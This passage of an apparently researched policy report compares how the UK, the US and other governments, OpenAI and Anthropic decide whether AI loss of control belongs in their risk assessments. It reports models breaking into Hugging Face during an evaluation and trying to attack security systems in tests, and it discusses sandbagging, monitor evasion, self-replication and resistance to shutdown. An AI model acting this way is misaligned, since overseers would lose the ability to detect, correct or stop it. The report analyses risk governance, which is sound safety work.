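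Dan Jarvis had faced a similar question about climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which a slow change becomes abrupt or hard to reverse. In October 2025, he replied in *Climate Change* (Jarvis, 2025) that the register covers acute events "likely to occur over the next two-five years", and that officials consider how longer-term trends affect those events. This is stricter than the register's method, under which hardly any entry is likely to occur. It also leaves a gap for any danger that builds up slowly and then arrives suddenly. Such a danger looks chronic while it builds up, and there may be little time left to prepare once it looks acute.

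The government could fairly reply that some forms of loss of control would be gradual. Companies and public bodies might hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, and no single moment would require an emergency response. Gradual loss of control belongs in an analysis of long-term trends, although the current one omits it. The objection to the split therefore applies only to sudden loss of control.

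Which department owns a risk may affect whether it enters the national assessment. The owner has to put the risk forward, score it and accept the duty to plan for it. The science department has already written the AI scenarios, but a threat that is in a department's own register may seem to be dealt with. The science department also promotes the AI industry, and Jarvis's answer paired protection from AI's risks with making the most of its potential for growth. It is unknown whether this has influenced anyone's decision. Independent chairs on the expert panels offer some protection against a department playing down its own risks, but a panel can only review the scenarios it receives.

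The 2026 additions suggest that the lack of a precedent is another obstacle, because officials find it easiest to add a risk after seeing an example of it. They learned from the 2024 IT outage which services fail together and how long those services take to restore. But they would have to invent much of a loss-of-control scenario, and experts could reasonably dispute every number in it.

Of these explanations, the split between acute and chronic risks has the most direct evidence, because a minister gave it. But it is a weak reason for leaving out a sudden AI incident, which would be an acute risk. The omission probably has several causes, in that officials can answer questions by calling AI a chronic risk, they can record the threat in the science department's register instead, and without a past event nobody has to reconsider the decision.

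### Would an entry help?

To add loss of control to the register, officials would have to choose a specific scenario. They could score one in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, disrupted one sector for a few weeks. It might be rated moderate, alongside the cyber attack on a water company. But this scenario would leave out the permanent loss of human control over AI that some people worry about, and a reader might conclude that officials had assessed that danger and found it modest. Something similar happened when officials put the deaths from a new infectious disease at about 200.

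But even a modest scenario would give the threat an owner, a duty to plan and a regular review. The government usually defends a short list of risks by pointing to its general emergency preparations. In October 2026 it partly conceded that these would not be enough for AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are organised to handle, and that the response would take new expertise and capabilities.

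The announcement shows that a threat can get attention without an entry in the register. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working out how to respond to incidents involving agents. Ministers are also considering changes to a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control, which they describe as autonomous systems evading human oversight. That definition is loose enough that a fairly minor incident could meet it.

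Four public bodies issued the announcement together, and a taskforce under the prime minister leads the wider work. The lead-department system exists to settle which of them would be in charge before an emergency happens.

The government also plans to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. If it introduces such reporting, the reports could give a department some of the evidence it needs to write a scenario and justify its score, such as how often AI agents escape their operators' control, how far they get and how long it takes to stop them.

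## AI in the risk assessments of the United States and other countries

British officials decide which dangers are plausible enough for a national assessment. In the United States, Congress made part of that decision itself in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022. The act ordered an assessment of dangers that could set back human civilisation worldwide, such as severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "intentional or accidental" threats from emerging technologies, which include AI.

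### Severity first, likelihood later

The definition in the U.S. Code covers any threat that could destroy critical infrastructure or significantly harm human civilisation, with no minimum probability. The Secretary of Homeland Security must send Congress a comprehensive list of such threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood". Experts then estimate the likelihood of the most worrying ones, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible". Officials therefore can't leave a threat off the list because it is improbable or because its likelihood can't be estimated.

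The final wording also sets a lower bar for severity than an earlier bill in the U.S. Congress, which covered threats that could harm or destroy civilisation "at the global scale" or lead to human extinction. An AI system that wrecked a country's power grid could now qualify even if it never endangered civilisation.

The Act covers the next 30 years, whereas Britain's register covers the next two or five. The longer period lets officials include dangers that are still developing, but it also means they have to judge what AI will be capable of in the 2050s.

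### What RAND could and could not quantify

The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) commissioned the assessment from a research centre run by RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the unclassified literature on six threats. It considers deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of what it calls human capability, which includes people's control over their own surroundings.

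A common definition of a global catastrophe requires more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, but people could lose control of their institutions to AI systems without reaching either threshold. Willis and colleagues also counted slow harms, such as those from gradually building AI into critical infrastructure. British officials would classify these harms as chronic and leave them unscored.

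| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About one supereruption in 15,000 years | Clear but incomplete geological record |
| Asteroid about 3 km across | About one in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
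| Pandemic | Natural pandemics expected to increase | Strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues thought the evidence was good enough to conclude that a catastrophe was very unlikely for only two kinds of threat, supervolcanoes and impacts by asteroids or comets. At the rates in the table, the chance over 30 years is about 0.2% for a supereruption and three in a million for a large asteroid impact. A list limited to threats with reliable numbers would have kept these two and might have dropped nuclear war.

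For the other threats, RAND's researchers wrote of "deep uncertainty", meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, which model to use, which probabilities to put into it or how to value the possible outcomes. They thought asking experts for numbers would not help much when the risk is so new or poorly understood. They also doubted that one scale could usefully compare an asteroid, whose orbit astronomers can calculate, with a war that depends on what a few leaders decide. Instead, they described how each catastrophe might unfold, what it would do and where someone could intervene. Congress had also asked for an estimate of all the risks combined, but RAND did not list this among its tasks.

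### AI as an amplifier and AI as the cause

Willis and colleagues mostly treated AI as something that makes other catastrophes more likely. In one of their nuclear scenarios, an AI system that advises military commanders wrongly reports an incoming strike, and a leader orders retaliation. They thought this scenario, in which a person still makes the decision, was much more likely than an AI system setting off a weapon by itself.

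For biological and chemical weapons, the assessment cited researchers who changed the goal of a drug-discovery AI model to reward toxicity and got designs for new chemical weapons. It added that making the molecules is a separate and difficult step. The assessment concluded that the evidence was inadequate to suggest that AI's effect on existing dangers would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

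They were more dismissive of a takeover by AI. They called its likelihood over a century "unknowable" and found "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur in the next 30 years". They also thought it unclear how losing control of a highly capable system would lead to a catastrophe, and described such scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

The 30-year judgement is the weakest part of the assessment. Its footnote cites two works, one about AI consciousness and one about whether language models really gain abilities suddenly. Neither subject settles whether people could lose control of AI by the 2050s. Willis and colleagues also warn in an earlier chapter that low confidence is not a proxy for low probability. By that rule, a lack of evidence leaves the likelihood of takeover uncertain over 30 years as well as over 100. A hurried official could easily read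 "no compelling evidence" as "very unlikely", which is what Willis and colleagues concluded about asteroids on much better grounds.

Willis and colleagues reported two surveys on AI risk to show what the AI community thinks, but did not adopt the figures as their own. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. In the other, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. That is about 25 times the chance of a supereruption over a similar period, but the supereruption estimate is based on the geological record, while the AI estimate is based on opinion. Many of the 80 also had a background in studying existential risk, so they may have been more worried than most.

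Their judgement is also dated. In 2026 Uuk and colleagues rated the laboratory evidence on loss of control "weakly plausible". This evidence is far from compelling, but it comes from experiments rather than thought exercises.

### On the list but without a plan

The Act put AI on the list of threats, but in RAND's recommendations Willis and colleagues applied another test, advising governments to develop plans once "adequate evidence" supported the assessment of a risk. For AI, they suggested ways to prevent a disaster, such as human oversight of high-stakes decisions, the ability to roll back a faulty system, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. They wrote "not applicable" for response and recovery, because the ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe were too uncertain. They suggested ways to recover from all five other threats.

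The Act contains a possible way around this problem. It requires the government to add an annex to its emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. According to the U.S. Code, planners must assume that critical infrastructure is down, state and local governments barely function, and the armed forces are too busy to help much. As with Britain's general preparations, they don't have to know what caused the catastrophe.

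Such a strategy would still be incomplete for AI. A solar storm ends by itself, but an AI system that had escaped control might keep interfering with the recovery, so responders would need a way to find and stop it.

RAND has since published a report by Somani and colleagues (2025) on strengthening emergency preparedness and response for loss-of-control incidents, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cites. Within about a year, then, RAND researchers were treating response as worth planning, even though nobody had yet settled how likely such an incident was.

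### What has followed from the Act

It is unclear whether the assessment has changed any government plan. RAND's report carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. FEMA is supposed to test the new strategy in a national exercise within a year after the annex is added, and Congress should get a report within a year after that. But the Act sets no deadline for adding the annex, so officials can delay the whole sequence without missing a deadline. No public record of the annex or the exercise is readily available, though officials may have completed either without publishing it.

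A council that President Trump appointed to review FEMA delivered its final report in 2026 after months of delay, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly in FEMA*.

The first report to Congress was due in December 2023, and later ones are due every ten years. That interval suits volcanoes better than AI, because the risk of a supereruption will hardly change before 2033, while an assessment of AI made in 2024 was already out of date by 2026. The Act does not prevent officials from updating their assessments sooner.

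Congress has considered more frequent reports on a narrower threat. A bill that passed the House of Representatives in November 2025 and then went to a Senate committee would require the department to report periodically on terrorists' use of generative AI, according to The Lobby News' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*. The bill concerns people who misuse AI, so it would not cover a system that caused harm without anyone intending it.

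### The intelligence agencies look for adversaries

The Annual Threat Assessment, which the US intelligence agencies published in March 2026, also emphasizes hostile people and states throughout. Gabbard (2026), the director of national intelligence, presented it to the Senate as the agencies' view of threats to American citizens, territory and interests, arranged by set priorities.

AI is prominent in the 2026 US Annual Threat Assessment. US intelligence agencies call it a "defining technology for the 21st century" and warn that adversaries are using it to strengthen their armed forces, cyber operations and global influence, according to The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads the assessment as treating AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power,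 with China as the leading competitor.

An assessment organised in this way can easily cover a rival government that uses AI in combat or overtakes the United States in developing it. Intelligence officers can study that government's intentions, spending and weapons. They have much less to study if the danger is an AI system that nobody directs, particularly one built by an American company. The prominence of AI in the assessment is therefore weak evidence of how seriously the agencies take loss of control.

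An assessment can also leave out threats that aren't speculative. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out that the 2026 assessment omits AI-made disinformation. People have already used AI to try to sway voters, so a lack of precedent or of a causal pathway can't explain the omission.

Willis and colleagues note that the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range forecasts for the US government, discussed existential risks in its 2021 report *Global Trends 2040*. The report, which looked about two decades ahead, described these risks as improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for. The council thought technology could both create and reduce them.

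### Other national methods

Other governments have chosen different scenarios and scales, and some of these choices would affect how AI is rated. In its 2020 national risk analysis, Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection scored accidents and natural hazards by their expected frequency, and deliberate acts by their plausibility. Officials using this method could include an AI-assisted attack without inventing a percentage for it. They would find it harder to score an accidental loss of control over an AI system, because it is hard to estimate the frequency of something that has never happened.

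The Swiss office also describes each hazard at three levels of intensity (significant, major and extreme) and analyses the major one in detail. The score does not apply to the extreme version, but readers can at least see that it exists. British officials set the extreme versions aside before scoring.

In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* (2023), the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson assessed a set of example risks while varying the time horizon, the scenario, the rule for ranking risks and the discount rate, which determines how much less an assessor counts harms that lie further in the future. Each choice affected how the risks were assessed and could therefore change their ranking. Boyd and Wilson complained that governments rarely explain or justify these choices.

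The time horizon alone can make a large difference. At RAND's rate, a supereruption has about a 0.03% chance of happening in the five years that Britain's register covers for natural hazards, and six times that over the 30 years in the American Act. The ranking rule also matters. If officials multiply probability by deaths, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 million deaths ranks equally with 10,000 certain deaths, but if they first discard every risk with a probability below 1%, they leave it out.

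Boyd and Wilson also found that national assessments leave out almost all the largest risks, including global catastrophes and threats to humanity's survival. To test whether this could be justified, they made assumptions that favoured leaving such risks out, counting only harm to people already alive and heavily discounting future harm. Even then, they found the largest risks to be far more important than their absence from national registers would suggest.

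This is a good argument against leaving out whole classes of catastrophe by default, and it doesn't depend on giving weight to people not yet born. It is less decisive for AI because the calculation needs a probability for each risk, and the available probabilities for an AI catastrophe are expert opinions of the kind RAND reported but would not rely on.

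## OpenAI's five tests for a tracked risk

To decide whether to put a threat on its list, OpenAI asks whether anyone can describe how AI would lead to severe harm, and whether testers can measure how close a model is to making that harm possible. It does not require a probability, which avoids the difficulty RAND had with AI, where nobody could defend an estimate. But a threat can stay off the list because nobody has built a test for it.

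### Four categories and a search for others

At first, OpenAI had no formal tests for deciding which risks to track. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself and to do AI research. OpenAI chose these categories by imagining catastrophes and looking for the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover them all. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm "many individuals", including risks to humanity's survival.

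OpenAI scored each category as low, medium, high or critical. It promised to release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any that still scored critical. A model would score medium for persuasion if it could produce content about as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and critical if its content could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. It would score critical for autonomy if, for example, it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction.

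The company called these levels "speculative", because the study of catastrophic AI risk had barely begun. It made promises that depended on them anyway.

OpenAI also expected its list to be incomplete, so it set up a workstream on "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified. Staff would follow outside research, watch how people misused the company's models and keep asking whether the list needed a new category.

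Version 2, from April 2025, has no such workstream, and OpenAI did not list its removal among the key changes. The company still promises to review the framework at least once a year, and its tracked categories whenever it learns something significant. These reviews are better suited to catching threats that somebody has raised than to finding ones nobody has thought of.

### What each test screens out

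Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The company based these tests partly on a framework by Meta.

A threat is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables a severe harm. Someone who argues that a very intelligent machine is bound to be dangerous would also have to explain what the machine would do and how that would kill people or destroy property. A pathway can pass this test even if several of its steps are unlikely.

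OpenAI calls a threat measurable only if the company can "construct or adopt" evaluations of abilities that closely track the potential for harm. This rules out dangers that depend mostly on things outside the model. Testers can measure how well a model explains a laboratory procedure, but they can't tell from testing the model alone whether a country's voters will stop believing the news.

A risk passes the severity test if there is a plausible threat model in which it causes thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Individual cases of fraud or harassment fail, however common they are. OpenAI handles lesser harms elsewhere in its safety work, and says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

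A harm is net new if the same kind of person could not cause it at the same scale and cost with tools like those of 2021 and no frontier AI. This screens out old dangers to which AI adds little. The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because an old danger counts if AI lets new kinds of people cause it. States have been able to make biological weapons for decades, but biological weapons made by novices would still be net new. If the comparison date moved forward with every release, a company could argue that its dangerous new model added nothing to what last year's models offered.

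OpenAI does take rivals' releases into account later, when it decides on safeguards. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if another laboratory had already released a similar one.

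Finally, the harm must be immediate, or unavoidable because no feasible remedy exists. A gradual loss of jobs would fail this test if governments could still respond to it. British officials similarly score only acute risks, but OpenAI's wording also covers slow harms that nobody could stop.

OpenAI can leave a threat off the list even if it passes all five tests. The company writes that it "may decide" to monitor a capability that presents a real risk. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff appointed by the company's leaders, reviews proposed changes to the framework. The leaders make the final decision, which the board can reverse.

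### Three threats compared

OpenAI has not published how each threat scored on each test, so most of the entries below are inferences from its definitions and stated reasons.

| Test | Help with biological weapons | Mass persuasion | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes: a novice gets expert help and makes a known pathogen | Passes: cheap, convincing content sways an election | Doubtful: OpenAI calls the threat model immature |
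| Measurable | Passes: tests cover five stages, from the idea to the release of a pathogen | Partly: OpenAI had scored its models, but the score may not predict harm | Doubtful: a realistic test could itself be dangerous |
| Severe | Passes: an outbreak could kill thousands or more | Probably fails: a manipulated election need not kill anyone | Depends on what the copies do |
| Net new | Passes: novices lacked this help in 2021 | Arguably passes: propaganda is old, but it was never almost free | Passes: computer worms copy themselves, but they don't earn money or change their plans |
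| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes: many could die before anyone contained the outbreak | Unclear: opinions change slowly, but election results are hard to reverse | Probably passes: the system resists shutdown |
| Outcome in 2025 | Tracked category | Removed | Research category |

Only biological weapons pass every test comfortably. They are also the threat most like the ones for which emergency planners already prepare.

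OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, shows how much judgement the tests leave to the company. In 2023 self-improvement and replication were both part of model autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI separated them and tracked only self-improvement, which it said could cause a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities, with severe consequences that would be hard to predict. That account of the harm is vague, and it is easier to say how a model that copies itself, gathers money and resists shutdown might hurt people. Yet OpenAI judged the threat models for replication too immature.

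Measurability probably explains much of the difference. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, the company can sustain five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months. Managers can observe both during ordinary work, but they have no comparable way to find out whether a model could survive on its own.

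### Why persuasion came off the list

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks even though its recent models had risen to medium on the persuasion scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The 2023 rules still allowed OpenAI to release models rated medium.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse, including covert influence campaigns. OpenAI also pointed to its work with C2PA, a group that develops standards for tracing the origin of digital content.

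A good argument for this approach is that the harm a persuasive text does depends heavily on who spreads it, to whom and through how many accounts, so two models with the same persuasion score could do very different amounts of damage. An evaluation before release can't capture those factors, but investigators who watch how people use the model can see a campaign develop.

But monitoring starts only after release, and none of the alternative measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold a model back. The 2023 rules would have required OpenAI to stop developing a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests, while version 2 has no separate threshold for that ability.

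The severity test is also a weak reason for dropping persuasion, because the 2023 definition of catastrophe already included the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars when persuasion was on the list. In 2023 OpenAI could list a capability because it was one component of a larger disaster. It thought extreme persuasion could be used to extract secrets and control nations, and it tested for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under the same heading. Version 2 instead requires a threat model within the capability area itself that ends in severe harm. An ability that is dangerous mainly in combination with others cannot easily meet that condition.

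OpenAI could have made persuasion a research category, since these categories can include capabilities that might only "contribute to" severe harm. It did this with nuclear and radiological threats when they failed to qualify for tracking, and it has not explained why it treated persuasion differently. Parts of the old persuasion category remain, with social engineering now included in the research category on long-range autonomy and deception in the one on undermining safeguards. Google DeepMind later added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

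### What a research category requires

Version 2 has five research categories. Two are autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological threats. The other three are long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions such as a cyber attack without human direction; sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than in real use; and the undermining of safeguards.

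For its research categories, OpenAI promises to work on threat models and measurement and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether the evidence justifies a change. OpenAI does not promise to test every major release for capabilities in the research categories, as it does for those in the tracked categories. It has also set no level at which a research capability would require it to add safeguards or stop, and no deadline for either tracking a research category or removing it from the list.

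Some research categories still affect how OpenAI handles tracked risks. For long-range autonomy, for example, OpenAI lists a report on its safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as a response if the model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity. If testers suspect sandbagging, they may have to judge the model's capabilities by the most cautious reading of its results. OpenAI calls these responses "potential", which leaves it room to choose others.

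OpenAI's potential response to autonomous replication is to convert it to a tracked category. OpenAI also defines the capability narrowly. The model must survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, without using an ability that OpenAI already tracks. A model that hacked its way onto other computers would therefore belong under cybersecurity. This avoids counting one danger twice, but the replication category then covers only escapes that need no serious hacking, which may be the hardest to imagine causing severe harm.

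### Threats that nobody can measure yet

Read literally, the measurability test requires only that OpenAI *can* construct an evaluation, so a threat should pass if a good test is feasible, even if nobody has written it. In practice, OpenAI seems to apply a stricter standard. When it announced version 2, it described tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". A threat can fail that standard merely because nobody has yet spent the time or money to build a test.

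Threats can also be hard to measure even when nobody has neglected them. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a research category largely because the necessary expertise is secret, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It did so even though it judged nuclear risks likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. The most realistic test of replication would be unethical to run, a point Uuk and colleagues made about dangerous properties in general. If models learn to sandbag, threats that OpenAI can measure today may also become harder to measure.

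The framework puts all these risks in the same holding category, though they call for different remedies. Where an evaluation is missing, more funding might produce one. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI needs government partners with access to secret information, and it says it will consult them. For replication, it may always have to rely on indirect evidence.

The best defence of the measurability test is practical. If OpenAI promised to stop when a model could replicate itself, but had no way to tell when that happened, its staff would have to ignore the promise or stop work on every model. A measurable threshold can force a decision, as it did in August 2026 when the company found that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

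The Astra decision also shows that OpenAI treats uncertainty inconsistently. Within tracked categories, it has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence", according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A model that might have critical hacking abilities therefore gets critical safeguards. But when OpenAI decides which threats to track, it sets no thresholds for those it can't measure, so a model that might be able to replicate itself gets more research.

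Recent experience suggests that OpenAI can build some missing tests quickly once it has a reason to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Hacking is easy to score, though, because an attack either works or fails.

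The other new test is closer to loss of control. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, the company set traps to see whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests that simulated the evaluation without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. The result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the trap would also have avoided it. Still, OpenAI developed a usable measurement within weeks of the incident, which makes it harder to argue that such behaviour was impossible to measure before.

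No outside body decides which evaluations OpenAI builds first. A company has a commercial reason to leave a category in research, since a new threshold could delay its products. There is no evidence that OpenAI has delayed an evaluation for this reason, but nothing in the framework would stop it from doing so.

Even when a threat passes the measurability test, OpenAI may measure it less thoroughly than it once did. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained on X in April 2025 that the company was quietly reducing its commitments because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is further training on specialised data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. The 2023 and 2025 versions of OpenAI's framework support his complaint. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test models it had fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. In 2025 it mentioned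 fine-tuning only as an example of what it might do if it planned to release a model's weights, the files that would let others run and retrain it. OpenAI did not mention this change in its list of key changes. It does still promise to test a version that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, so its testing is not limited to the version released to the public.

### A second list, for regulators

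In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) said its older document "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The company now has two lists of threats, and some threats have a different status on each.

The newer list covers cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For this list, OpenAI looks for "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm instead of applying the five tests. The threshold for severity is much lower, and a threat does not have to be net new or irremediable to be included.

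OpenAI therefore added harmful manipulation a year after it dropped persuasion. The category covers the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour at scale in ways that cause serious harm, including election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". Unlike for its other categories, it has not set risk tiers, which are graded levels of capability, or estimated the probability and severity of harm. It repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

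The return of manipulation has changed little in practice so far. OpenAI's general promises in the document apply to it, including a promise not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But the document gives no tiers or estimates for manipulation, so an outsider cannot tell what level would be unacceptable. Under the 2023 framework, an outsider could at least have compared a model's score with a published limit.

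OpenAI did more to address loss of control. Its definition follows the loose wording of the European code of practice and adds autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The *Preparedness Framework* scatters this risk across self-improvement, several research categories and the safeguards for other threats, while the 2026 document brings it together in three tiers.

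A first-tier model can complete complex tasks, but not as well as human experts, and deceives only in narrow situations that testers set up. A second-tier model performs roughly as well as an expert on long projects and reliably evades many kinds of evaluation. A third-tier model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and hides its behaviour so well that monitors cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

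The third tier is defined partly by monitors failing to detect the models in it. Testers could still recognise such a model from its other abilities, or by training a model to hide and finding that their monitors miss it. But if monitoring found nothing, that would prove little, since the result would be the same for a third-tier model.

OpenAI says that these tiers, apart from those for self-improvement, remain exploratory and may change substantially. It does not attach particular safeguards to any of them or promise to halt development if a model reaches the third. The *Preparedness Framework* does contain that kind of promise, but it covers loss of control only where the danger comes through a tracked category.

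### Changes since July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in and Astra raised doubts about the 2025 version of the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought the models in the break-in might already have passed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and noted that the framework was a voluntary commitment. OpenAI responded to the two events by changing its training and promising to revise the framework.

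OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. It had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity at every step and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the work it monitors.

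OpenAI's earlier monitoring failed because the company had chosen to concentrate on the work it considered most dangerous, which did not include the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what that model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," he said. In 2023 OpenAI had a workstream for roughly that purpose.

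It is uncertain who will now maintain the framework. OpenAI gave that job to a dedicated Preparedness team in 2023. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company had written in version 2 of the framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but it had not done so and assessed Astra under the 2025 text. It judged its new safeguards sufficient for release.

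That assessment brought part of the loss-of-control risk under a tracked category. OpenAI said it had to guard against both criminals using Astra and Astra itself taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The 2025 text already allowed for this, and Astra was the first case in which it carried Critical-level duties. But those duties depend on the model's hacking skill, so a model that escaped human control by persuading people or earning money, without being an exceptional hacker, would not trigger them.

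OpenAI has since added procedures alongside the framework. On 16 September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. Regular reports could supply the evidence that research categories lack. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposed that developers should have to document the safety of every frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning before continuing it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful actions. The requirement would apply whether or not the model had reached a threshold in a tracked category, so it could cover dangers that fail the five tests. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

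By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published a third version of the *Preparedness Framework* or said which categories one would contain. Its leaders had meanwhile become much more direct about the danger. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But under the framework, a model's ability to replicate and resist shutdown was still a research category, with no threshold at which OpenAI had to stop.

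## Anthropic's choice of threat models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published its first safety framework in September 2023, before any of its rivals. For more than two years its *Responsible Scaling Policy* worked much like OpenAI's framework, with capability thresholds that triggered stricter safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced most of this system with periodic Risk Reports, in which it argues how large each risk is. Anthropic can make such an argument about a threat that nobody knows how to measure, so the new method could include threats that fail OpenAI's tests. The new policy added sabotage by AI systems, which is very hard to measure, and dropped cyber attacks and nuclear weapons.

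### The thresholds of 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, version 2.0 made it a "checkpoint" instead. A model that reached the checkpoint would get more testing, and Anthropic would speed up its preparations, but safeguards would not automatically tighten. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had wanted "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats", and later decided that replication at the levels it had first considered did not call for stricter safeguards. OpenAI demoted the same threat six months after version 2.0, on the grounds that its threat models were immature.

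Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could greatly advance AI research, which Anthropic thought "could lead to rapid, unpredictable advances in AI". In March 2025, version 2.1 split this threshold into two levels and added a second weapons threshold, for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) had four thresholds. Two concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of these was for models that would significantly help people with basic technical training, and the other was for models that would help state programmes. The remaining two concerned AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate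 AI progress.

Anthropic set no threshold for cyber operations. It made them the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that needed "significant investigation". The company could not yet say what level of hacking ability would be dangerous or which safeguards it would require. It also thought stricter safeguards might be unnecessary, because defenders could use the same ability. It promised to test models for hacking ability, before or after release, and to document notable results. OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity with full thresholds.

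Anthropic mentioned persuasion only in a footnote, as a capability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". It published no formal tests for choosing threat models. It said it had relied on commissioned research, experts, forecasters, other companies and internal discussion.

### What version 3 added and removed

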